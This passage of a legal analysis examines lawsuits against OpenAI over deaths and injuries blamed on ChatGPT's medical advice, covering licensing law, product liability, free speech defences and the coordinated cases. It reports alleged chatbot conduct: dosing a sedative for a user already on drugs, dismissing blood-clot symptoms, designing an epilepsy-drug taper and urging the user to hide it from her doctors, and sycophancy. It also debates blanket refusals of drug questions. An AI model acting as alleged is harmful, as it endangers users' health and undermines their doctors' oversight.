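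The family's reading of section 2052 would bar every version of ChatGPT from giving personal medical advice in California, even one that made fewer mistakes than doctors, because only people can hold a medical license there. That would protect users like Sam, but it would also take away help from people who cannot find or afford a doctor. A judge might hesitate to impose such a ban through a law written long before chatbots existed and prefer to leave the decision to lawmakers.

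### The rule against AI that poses as a clinician

California lawmakers addressed part of the problem in 2025 with AB 489, which added section 4999.9 to the Business and Professions Code. The governor signed it on October 11, more than four months after Sam died. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) does two main things.

The California law extends existing restrictions on professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. Nixon Peabody's *Proposed California law seeks to curb AI tools impersonating health care providers* (2025) gives the example of section 2054, which bars unlicensed people from using letters or terms that suggest they are physicians. An AI company now breaks these rules if its advertising or chatbot uses a forbidden title.

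The law also bans any term or phrase in an AI system that "indicates or implies" that its advice comes from "a natural person", meaning a human, with a health care license. Each use of a forbidden phrase is a separate violation. The bill's author gave the example of a "nurse advice" chat box and said consumers should be able to trust that a licensed human nurse is behind it.

No published excerpt of Sam's chats shows ChatGPT claiming to be a doctor or a nurse, and Sam knew he was talking to a chatbot. PPC Land reports that the family's lawyers still consider its dosage advice and assessments of his tolerance to be what the law was meant to prevent. They make the argument more fully in the Winters complaint, where they say ChatGPT implied it had a license by assessing his condition with a professional's "authority and confidence".

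That reading stretches the statute a long way. A confident tone may lead people to trust a chatbot too much, but it doesn't suggest that a human doctor is typing. Lawmakers could have banned personal medical advice from AI directly, but they passed a narrower rule about titles and impersonation, which drew no known opposition and passed the Assembly 79 to 0. OpenAI could cite AB 489 as evidence that lawmakers expected chatbots to give some health advice, since they titled the new chapter "Health Advice From Artificial Intelligence" and did not prohibit such advice. The family can reply that the new rule did not change section 2052.

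### Can the 2026 rule reach a death in 2025?

Sam died seven months before AB 489 took effect. California courts presume that a new law does not change the legal consequences of past events unless lawmakers clearly said that it should, and the text of AB 489 contains no such statement. OpenAI's conduct before Sam's death is therefore very unlikely to have violated section 4999.9, which AB 489 created.

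The family could try to get around this by arguing that AB 489 only clarified what earlier law already meant. In *Western Security Bank v. Superior Court* (1997), the California Supreme Court explained that such a law can apply to past events. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that AB 489 "clarifies" the title restrictions and was intended to make it "crystal clear" that they apply to AI.

Other legislative records suggest the opposite. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) says the law then in force "explicitly applies only to the misrepresentation of individuals or corporations" as medical providers. The official digest of the final bill describes the bill as "expanding the scope of existing crimes". Even if the exception applied, it would probably cover only the older title restrictions, not the new ban on implying that a licensed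 human is giving the advice.

Section 2052 doesn't have this problem because it was in force throughout Sam's use of ChatGPT. It also better fits what ChatGPT told him, so the family would lose little if a judge dismissed the part of the claim based on AB 489.

### How a family can sue over a licensing law

Neither statute expressly lets a private person sue. Prosecutors enforce section 2052, and AB 489 gives enforcement to the licensing boards, which can ask a court for an injunction. California courts are reluctant to infer a private right to sue. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the state Supreme Court held that a card dealer who was required to share his tips could not sue directly under the tip law, because lawmakers had not clearly indicated that workers could. The court said he might be able to bring other kinds of claims.

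The lawyers in the Winters case use one of those other kinds, an ordinary negligence claim supported by section 669 of the Evidence Code. The Turner-Scott complaint probably takes the same approach, since PPC Land lists its licensing claim as a negligence claim. Bloomberg Law mentions a claim under the AI rule, but PPC Land lists only one licensing claim, so the Turner-Scott lawyers apparently rely on both statutes in one claim.

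Under section 669, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the plaintiff proves four things:

- The defendant violated a statute.
- The violation caused the death or injury.
- The harm was the kind that lawmakers meant the statute to prevent.
- The injured person belonged to the group that the statute protects.

The third and fourth points should be fairly easy to establish under section 2052, because licensing laws exist to protect the public from dangerous treatment by untrained people, and Sam was a member of the public who died after asking for advice about drugs. A jury would probably decide the first two.

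This presumption is the main advantage of the licensing claim. In an ordinary negligence claim, the family must prove that OpenAI was careless. With the presumption, OpenAI would have to prove that it did what a reasonable company trying to obey the law would have done. That could be difficult if the court had already found that ChatGPT was practicing medicine.

Causation would still be a problem for Sam's family. The same advice would have been no safer with a license, so OpenAI can argue that the lack of one did not cause Sam's death. New York's highest court accepted this reasoning in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), holding that an unlicensed chiropractor's patient, who became paralyzed, had to prove the treatment itself was careless. New York lawmakers later changed the rule. Sam's family could address the problem with testimony that a competent clinician would have given different advice, as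 Smolin, the toxicologist SFGATE interviewed, has already said. They would also need to prove that Sam acted on the advice, as with their other claims.

The money at stake is mostly the same as in those claims. Section 1029.8 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a court triple the damages when someone without a required license injures a person, but it caps the increase at $10,000.

### ChatGPT Health and the requested pause

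ChatGPT Health is a separate part of ChatGPT where users can ask health questions and connect their medical records and other health data. OpenAI launched it in January 2026 in a limited release. The company says the product is meant "to support, not replace, medical care", according to PPC Land, and that it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

The family wants a court to pause the service until independent experts find it safe. Meetali Jain, one of their lawyers, said in the press release that OpenAI should have to prove this through "rigorous scientific testing and independent oversight". ChatGPT stored a note about Sam's drug problem and still suggested a sedative, so his family has reason to doubt that giving it more medical information would make its advice safer.

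OpenAI defends ChatGPT Health partly by pointing to demand. The Winters complaint quotes OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. These people will keep asking whether or not ChatGPT Health exists, and a chatbot with access to a user's prescriptions could in principle detect a dangerous interaction that a general chatbot would miss. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Gizmodo that more than 250 practicing physicians in dozens of countries provide "continuous feedback" on the service. This shows that OpenAI gets medical advice, but it is not independent testing.

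In the best-known independent test, which the family's lawyers cite, ChatGPT Health missed more than half of the emergencies. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York gave it 60 medical scenarios, each in 16 variations, and checked how urgently it told the patient to get care. According to PPC Land's summary, it recognized classic emergencies such as strokes but showed its warnings for people in crisis inconsistently.

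These results support the family's request for outside testing more than they support a complete pause. The researchers used written scenarios, so their figures do not show how often real users come to harm, or what those users would have done without the service. Someone who would otherwise have ignored a symptom might benefit even from imperfect advice. But the errors were very dangerous, because a patient with failing lungs could die if told to wait a day or two.

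Even strong evidence against ChatGPT Health might not be enough to get the service paused through this lawsuit. Sam died before it existed, and he got his advice from ordinary ChatGPT. The family's lawyers therefore need to show that both services are part of one continuing business practice of giving people personal medical advice without a license or adequate safeguards. AB 489 is more useful here than in the claim over Sam's death, because it has applied to ChatGPT Health from the start. The lawyers would still have to find a phrase in the service or its advertising that suggests the advice comes from a licensed human.

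The Unfair Competition Law helps the plaintiffs somewhat because it lets courts issue injunctions against a business that "has engaged" in unlawful practices, as well as one that still does. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a person who meets the law's requirements can seek an injunction that mainly benefits the public. Turner-Scott would not have to be a ChatGPT Health user, but she would have to show that she or Sam lost money or property.

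To meet that requirement, the Winters complaint argues that he paid for ChatGPT with valuable personal data. Sam's family could say the same about his thousands of messages. Courts have disagreed about whether giving up personal data counts as losing property.

A judge would also want to know exactly what OpenAI had to do before restarting the service. News reports on the family's demand do not say who would certify the service, which tests it would have to pass or how many mistakes would be acceptable. OpenAI could argue that such decisions belong to the FDA, which regulates some medical software.

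Pausing ChatGPT Health might not protect many people, because its users could take the same questions to ordinary ChatGPT, which Sam used. The family's separate demand for fixed refusals would address his situation more directly, because it would apply to ordinary ChatGPT.

### The Winters and epilepsy suits

Scott Winters, 55, is alive and can testify about how ChatGPT's advice affected him. He had spent years seeing doctors who, he says, largely dismissed his symptoms. According to his complaint, dated July 21, 2026, he uploaded X-rays and lab results to ChatGPT, which diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It allegedly advised him to rest in a recliner and avoid moving much, and said his dizzy spells would not count as serious until he had at least eight to ten more.

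On July 13, 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. According to the complaint, his doctors said immobility had probably caused the clots. Hours earlier, he had told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, which can be a sign of a clot in a leg vein. ChatGPT allegedly replied that this was "not something dangerous".

If these allegations are true, they fit section 2052 better than Sam's chats do, because ChatGPT named a disorder, planned a treatment and told Winters that he did not need urgent care. Winters also wasn't mixing drugs or trying to get high. But he lives in Florida, and section 2052 covers treatment "in this state", so his lawyers will have to argue that OpenAI practiced medicine in California by running ChatGPT from there. Sam's family does not have that difficulty, because he lived and died in California. Both suits have the same problem with AB 489, because Winters's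 emergency also came before the law took effect.

The epilepsy suit avoids that problem because Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer from China, died in February 2026, the month after AB 489 took effect. Her parents sued OpenAI in California on October 27. They allege that ChatGPT was effectively practicing medicine when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that she went from 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to none. The parents also allege that ChatGPT advised her to hide the changes from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*.

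In California, even alternative practitioners who disclose that they have no license cannot legally advise someone to stop taking a prescribed drug. That makes Wan's case a particularly strong test of section 2052, if her parents can prove what ChatGPT told her. AB 489 may be less useful to them because, although the timing is better, they would still need evidence that ChatGPT implied that a licensed human was advising her.

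Her case also shows how hard it would be to write a good rule. Gringras's *IatroBench* penalized models for refusing to give a tapering schedule to a patient who was running out of Xanax and could not find a doctor. Wan apparently had doctors and enough medicine. A rule banning all such schedules would have protected her but left the Xanax patient without help, whereas a careful clinician would treat the two requests very differently.

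OpenAI faces a similar accusation about legal advice. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued it in federal court in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT practiced law without a license by helping a woman try to reopen a case she had settled. She filed 21 motions with ChatGPT's help, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI replied that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*.

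No court appears to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI practiced medicine through ChatGPT, in Sam's case or in the later ones.

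## Whether ChatGPT is a product in law, and where the courts stand

The family's two strict liability claims treat ChatGPT as a product, like a car or a power tool, while the licensing claim treats its advice as a professional service. OpenAI has argued in filings in other families' suits that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No California appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot is a product.

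### What the label changes

Whether ChatGPT is a product matters because strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, covers only products. A company that provides a service usually has to pay only if it was careless, and publishers have even more protection. Slides on chatbot liability from George Mason University (2026) describe product law as well developed and, in some people's view, "highly punitive".

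California judges created strict liability to deal with mass production. The SCOCAblog essay *The platform is the product* traces the doctrine to Justice Roger Traynor's opinion in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. Traynor argued that manufacturers can foresee dangers their customers cannot, and can insure against them as a cost of doing business. The California Supreme Court adopted his view in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963).

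Courts did not extend strict product liability to services because customers usually deal directly with the provider and can more easily show what the provider did wrong. In *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), for example, the court held that a pharmacy was not strictly liable for a harmful prescription drug, because a pharmacist mainly provides a professional service.

ChatGPT resembles both a product and a service. OpenAI distributes the same software to hundreds of millions of people, who can't inspect it and never deal with an employee. But ChatGPT also answered Sam's questions about his own body and drug use, as a pharmacist might. SCOCAblog argues that a service depends on human judgment, and that a company makes a product when it replaces that judgment with an automated system, giving an AI medical app as one example.

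That argument would help the family with a tension in their own case. In a Tech Justice Law press release, Jain calls ChatGPT a "defective AI product", while Bergman says it gave advice "like a medical professional", and professional advice is the standard example of a service. California lets plaintiffs plead inconsistent theories and choose between them later, but OpenAI's lawyers will surely quote the licensing claim when they argue that ChatGPT is not a product.

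### The mushroom guide and the aeronautical chart

The closest precedent on dangerous advice is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). In 1988, two people foraging for wild mushrooms relied on a reference book, *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, to decide which were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, which had bought copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for the publisher.

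The judges reasoned that the book's paper and binding might be a product, but the ideas in it were not. They feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing their ideas. They also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no general duty to check whether its books are accurate.

The readers had pointed to earlier decisions that treated aeronautical charts as products. One of these, *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), followed a 1964 airliner crash near Las Vegas. The chart's words and figures were all correct, but its two drawings of the airport approach, one from above and one from the side, appeared to have the same scale when they did not. The trial judge found the chart defective, and the Ninth Circuit agreed.

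In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit said that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was like a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

OpenAI can compare ChatGPT to the book in *Winter*. ChatGPT's last known answer to Sam was a few paragraphs about drugs, which he could check or ignore. *Winter* would probably protect the publisher of a medical handbook that printed the same dose, and OpenAI can argue that ideas don't become a product just because software wrote them down.

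The family can compare ChatGPT to the chart because ChatGPT gave Sam an instruction for his situation at that moment. The family can also use the Las Vegas case to answer OpenAI's point that ChatGPT correctly warned him about alcohol. The chart was accurate too, but its layout misled pilots who had to act on it quickly. A dose listed under "Your Best Move Right Now" could similarly mislead a sick and drowsy user.

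The comparison with the chart is imperfect, because a pilot landing by instruments has little choice but to trust the chart, while Sam could have closed the chat. But OpenAI is also a poor match for Putnam, which had only distributed someone else's book. OpenAI trained the system that wrote the answer and tested how well it handled health questions, so the reasons for excusing a publisher from checking every fact are much weaker in its case. *Winter* also doesn't bind California's state courts, because it is a federal court's interpretation of state law.

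### How courts have classified apps

Courts in California have disagreed about whether apps are products. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, young people blamed Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube for addiction, depression and self-harm. SCOCAblog reports that the judge dismissed their product claims partly because nobody can touch a social media platform. She thought product law was a poor fit and negligence law was better suited to new technology.

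*Neville v. Snap* is closer to Sam's case because it concerns drug deaths. Families sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, after young people died from fentanyl they had bought from other users. Snap argued that its app was a service. The judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and allowed the product claims to go ahead. He reasoned that a demurrer, which is decided before anyone has gathered evidence, comes too early to settle how the law applies to a new technology.

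The federal judge in a large group of social media cases took a third approach. She asked whether each disputed feature resembled a physical product in how people received and used it, and declined to classify whole platforms. Courts have also split over the Uber app. Two California courts decided that it mainly provides a transportation service, but a federal court applying California law decided it is a product.

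A feature-by-feature analysis would fit some of the Turner-Scott complaint. Memory and the prompts to keep talking are software features that work in much the same way for everyone. But the family alleges that the main harm came from what ChatGPT wrote about Xanax, which a judge might regard as content rather than a product feature.

The family can reasonably reply that a court can separate drug dealers' Snapchat messages from the app's design because the dealers write them, whereas ChatGPT's answers have no outside author. If OpenAI trained GPT-4o badly, the defect would show up in its answers, so a rule that excluded them would make most chatbot defects impossible to challenge.

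None of these decisions binds the judge in Sam's case, because trial courts in California do not have to follow one another.

### What *Garcia* decided

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on a chatbot. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, sued the company behind Character.AI in federal court in Florida. On May 21, 2025, ten days before Sam died, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims.

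Legal guides describe the ruling differently. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that whether the chatbot was a product "remained open". Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says that the court treated it as a product to the extent that the claims arose from design defects "rather than ideas or expression". Chambers is closer to the order, in which Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, but that claims about the ideas expressed in it fell outside product law. She also reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible, so Garcia could rely on what the chatbot had written to her son.

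Sam's family can make the same argument, that GPT-4o's memory, sycophancy and weakened refusals made the drug advice possible. Their case is somewhat harder than Garcia's, though, because they object mainly to the advice itself, while some of the defects she alleged, such as the failure to check users' ages, had little to do with any particular message.

Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties settled before anyone decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, as Mondaq notes. Conway was also applying Florida law, so a California judge may find her reasoning persuasive but does not have to adopt it.

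### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), courts have also applied it to private lawsuits, because damages can silence a speaker as effectively as a fine.

OpenAI appears to be using this defense in a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she argues the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. OpenAI has also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

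In Sam's case, OpenAI could argue that information about drugs is speech even when it is wrong, and that adults have a right to receive it. It could also argue that a large award would push chatbot makers to refuse all drug questions, including those where a good answer might save a life. The family's lawyers allege that OpenAI told its models to inform users about drugs without preaching, which gives this defense some support because OpenAI could describe that instruction as an editorial choice, like a magazine's decision about tone.

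The family can first argue that ChatGPT's answers are not OpenAI's speech. Nobody at OpenAI wrote the message about Xanax, and the company would be unlikely to say it meant to express what the message said. In *Garcia*, Conway was not prepared to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that stage, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model are speech. She did let Character.AI rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, so the issue would have come up again if the case had continued.

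Even if ChatGPT's answers are speech, two California decisions suggest that First Amendment protection may depend on the circumstances. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old sued Ozzy Osbourne and his record company after their son shot himself while listening to Osbourne's music. A state appeals court ruled that the First Amendment barred the suit, noting that Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier and was not interacting with particular listeners.

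*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) reached the opposite result. A Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, reasoning that the First Amendment does not excuse a physical injury just because it was caused by words.

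Sam's last conversation resembles *Weirum* more than *McCollum*, because ChatGPT was answering one person about something he might do within minutes. But OpenAI can point out that the station in *Weirum* invented the contest and urged people to hurry, while Sam raised the idea of taking Xanax and ChatGPT warned him first.

The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle to the injunction than to damages. The family wants ChatGPT to refuse questions about illicit drugs, and such an order would also block accurate safety information for adults. Judges are especially wary of orders that restrict future speech. An order requiring ChatGPT to display a warning, or to stop suggesting doses of one sedative to people who have taken another, would be easier to defend.

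### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. OpenAI listed it among its defenses in the Raine case.

*Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) shows how strong the protection can be. Wesley Greer bought heroin from someone he had met on a social website and died because it contained fentanyl. His mother argued that the site's software had steered him toward a group about heroin and alerted him to replies there. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the company because other users had written the posts.

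Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for information it is responsible for creating or developing "in whole or in part", and ChatGPT wrote its own answers to Sam. OpenAI could argue that GPT-4o repackages what other people have written, and SFGATE did trace some of its cough syrup vocabulary to Reddit. But no Reddit user wrote the advice ChatGPT gave Sam about his dose of kratom and his nausea. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for this technology, which probably doesn't help OpenAI, although his opinion doesn't decide what the law means.

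The family can also argue that their claims are about design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after young men died in a high-speed crash. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect Snap, because the parents were objecting to a feature the company had built. Section 230 is probably OpenAI's weakest legal defense, although no appeals court appears to have applied it to a chatbot's own words.

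### Which claims survive if ChatGPT is not a product

Only two of the family's nine claims, strict liability for design and for failure to warn, depend directly on whether ChatGPT is a product. The negligence versions of both could continue even if it is not, although OpenAI could cite *Winter* to argue that it had no duty to users who relied on ChatGPT's words.

The social media litigation shows that plaintiffs can win on negligence without product claims. In March 2026, after the judge in *K.G.M.* had dismissed those claims, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms. It awarded $6 million, including punitive damages, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. Rachel Lanier helped lead that trial and is now co-lead counsel in the coordinated cases against OpenAI.

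The licensing claim would also survive, and might become more persuasive if the court accepted OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service. The negligent undertaking claim against Altman concerns his own conduct, so it does not require ChatGPT to be a product either. The Unfair Competition Law covers services as well as goods. The wrongful death claim and the survival action can continue as long as at least one of the claims they depend on does.

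A ruling that ChatGPT is not a product would still weaken the family's case, because they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. They would also lose the risk-benefit test, which can require OpenAI to defend the design.

OpenAI would gain more from winning on the First Amendment or Section 230 than from persuading a judge that ChatGPT is a service, because either defense can defeat negligence claims as well as product liability claims.

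### The coordinated cases

Many of these issues are now before one judge in San Francisco. California courts can use a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding to combine suits from different counties that raise common questions. The one against OpenAI is number 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The name is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. The lawyers who requested the proceeding had proposed the name "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation".

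Those lawyers included Jain and Bergman. In November 2025 they asked the courts to coordinate eight suits, seven of their own and the Raines'. In their brief, they argued that the suits involved the same defendants and the same version of ChatGPT, that OpenAI would probably raise the same defenses in each, and that separate judges might reach conflicting decisions in an area with very few appeals court rulings.

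OpenAI and Altman supported the request, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026). A single judge would save them from arguing the same points in several courtrooms, and they had already asked for a pause in the litigation. Other plaintiffs opposed it: Adam Raine's father, Matthew, and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son killed her. The order does not include their reasons. The Raines had sued more than two months before the other families in the original request, so they had the most to lose from waiting.

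Judge Stephen M. Murphy heard the request on January 30, 2026 and granted it on February 3. By then, four more suits had brought the total to 12. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. The extra one may be Taylor Rose Knowlton's suit, which the lawyers had listed without showing that they had given proper notice. Murphy left that suit for the next judge to consider.

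Murphy paused all 12 suits until a trial judge took over the group. Neither side could file motions about evidence or continue arguing over whether a complaint was legally sufficient, though they still had to discuss outstanding disputes about documents. He also named the First Appellate District, the state appeals court for the San Francisco area, to review decisions in these cases.

The cases are now before Judge Ethan Schulman. Murphy's pause should have ended when a trial judge took over, although that judge can order another.

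The group has grown quickly. Lanier's firm counted 19 suits when it announced her appointment, and The San Francisco Focal counted 33 on December 1, 2026. A party that wants to add a suit asks the trial judge, and the other parties can object. The judge considers how much the suit has in common with the rest, how far it has progressed, and whether handling it separately would waste time or lead to conflicting rulings. Some plaintiffs prepare for this by filing their complaints as related to the group. Paul Hebert, who alleges that ChatGPT caused him months of psychological harm, did so on May 6, 2026, Tech Observer reported.

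Each suit remains a separate case with its own facts and damages, unlike in a class action. The judge can decide shared legal questions once, organize one exchange of documents and testimony for all the suits, and choose a few cases to try first.

### Whether the Nelson suit has joined

No published court document or news report appears to say whether Turner-Scott and Scott's suit is one of the 33. It probably is, or soon will be, because their lawyers helped create the proceeding, the suit is already in San Francisco Superior Court, and it concerns the same model.

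The suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide, also suggests this. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced it on October 16 with the Social Media Victims Law Center and said it was expected to join the group. Within seven weeks, the Focal described it as one of the coordinated cases. It would be odd for the same lawyers to bring in a suit from October and leave out one from May.

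The main reason to doubt that Sam's case belongs with the original 12 suits is that it is about drugs. Those suits allege psychological harm, including delusions and encouragement of suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI could object that questions of toxicology and medical licensing don't belong with them. But Sam's case and the original suits raise the same questions about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, why the model flattered users and whether it is a product. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the shared issue broadly, as whether GPT-4o is a defective product.

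Joining would help the family get evidence. OpenAI's records on reward signals, launch testing and memory would be relevant to nearly every suit in the group, and 33 sets of plaintiffs can share the cost of obtaining and studying them. But if Schulman begins with trials about suicide, Sam's family could wait years for their own. They might also have to accept legal arguments that other lawyers developed for different facts.

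Nobody appears to have published a ruling from Schulman on whether ChatGPT is a product, or a trial date for Sam's case. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* said the families were still "learning whether the law can hold the frontier AI developer responsible".

Schulman could dismiss the product claims early, as the judge in *K.G.M.* did, or wait for evidence, as in *Neville*. Waiting seems wiser for a chatbot, because whether it counts as a product may depend on how much of a reply comes from design choices and how much from the user's question. If Sam's suit is in the group, any ruling will probably apply to it, unless Schulman limits the ruling to facts that differ from Sam's. If it isn't, another judge in the same courthouse could reach a different conclusion.

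The losing side could ask the First Appellate District to review the ruling before trial. Appeals courts refuse most such requests, but they sometimes accept one that raises a new question affecting many cases. A published decision would bind trial courts throughout California unless another appeals court disagreed, and the state Supreme Court could decide the question finally.

### Other suits raising the same questions

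A federal court could rule on some of these questions first. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI over two deaths, because the state cases would not resolve all of the federal suit's claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). If he later decides whether ChatGPT is a product under California law, Schulman can consider his reasoning but won't have to follow it.

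*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued on October 14, 2026, in separate but coordinated suits with long identical passages. The Florida Attorney General, who had sued in June, relies partly on a state law against unfair and deceptive business practices and alleges that Altman "personally directed" ChatGPT's design and safety policies. Such consumer protection laws generally cover services as well as goods, so the states may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI could still raise the First Amendment and Section 230 as defenses, and courts might rule on both before Sam's case reaches a jury.
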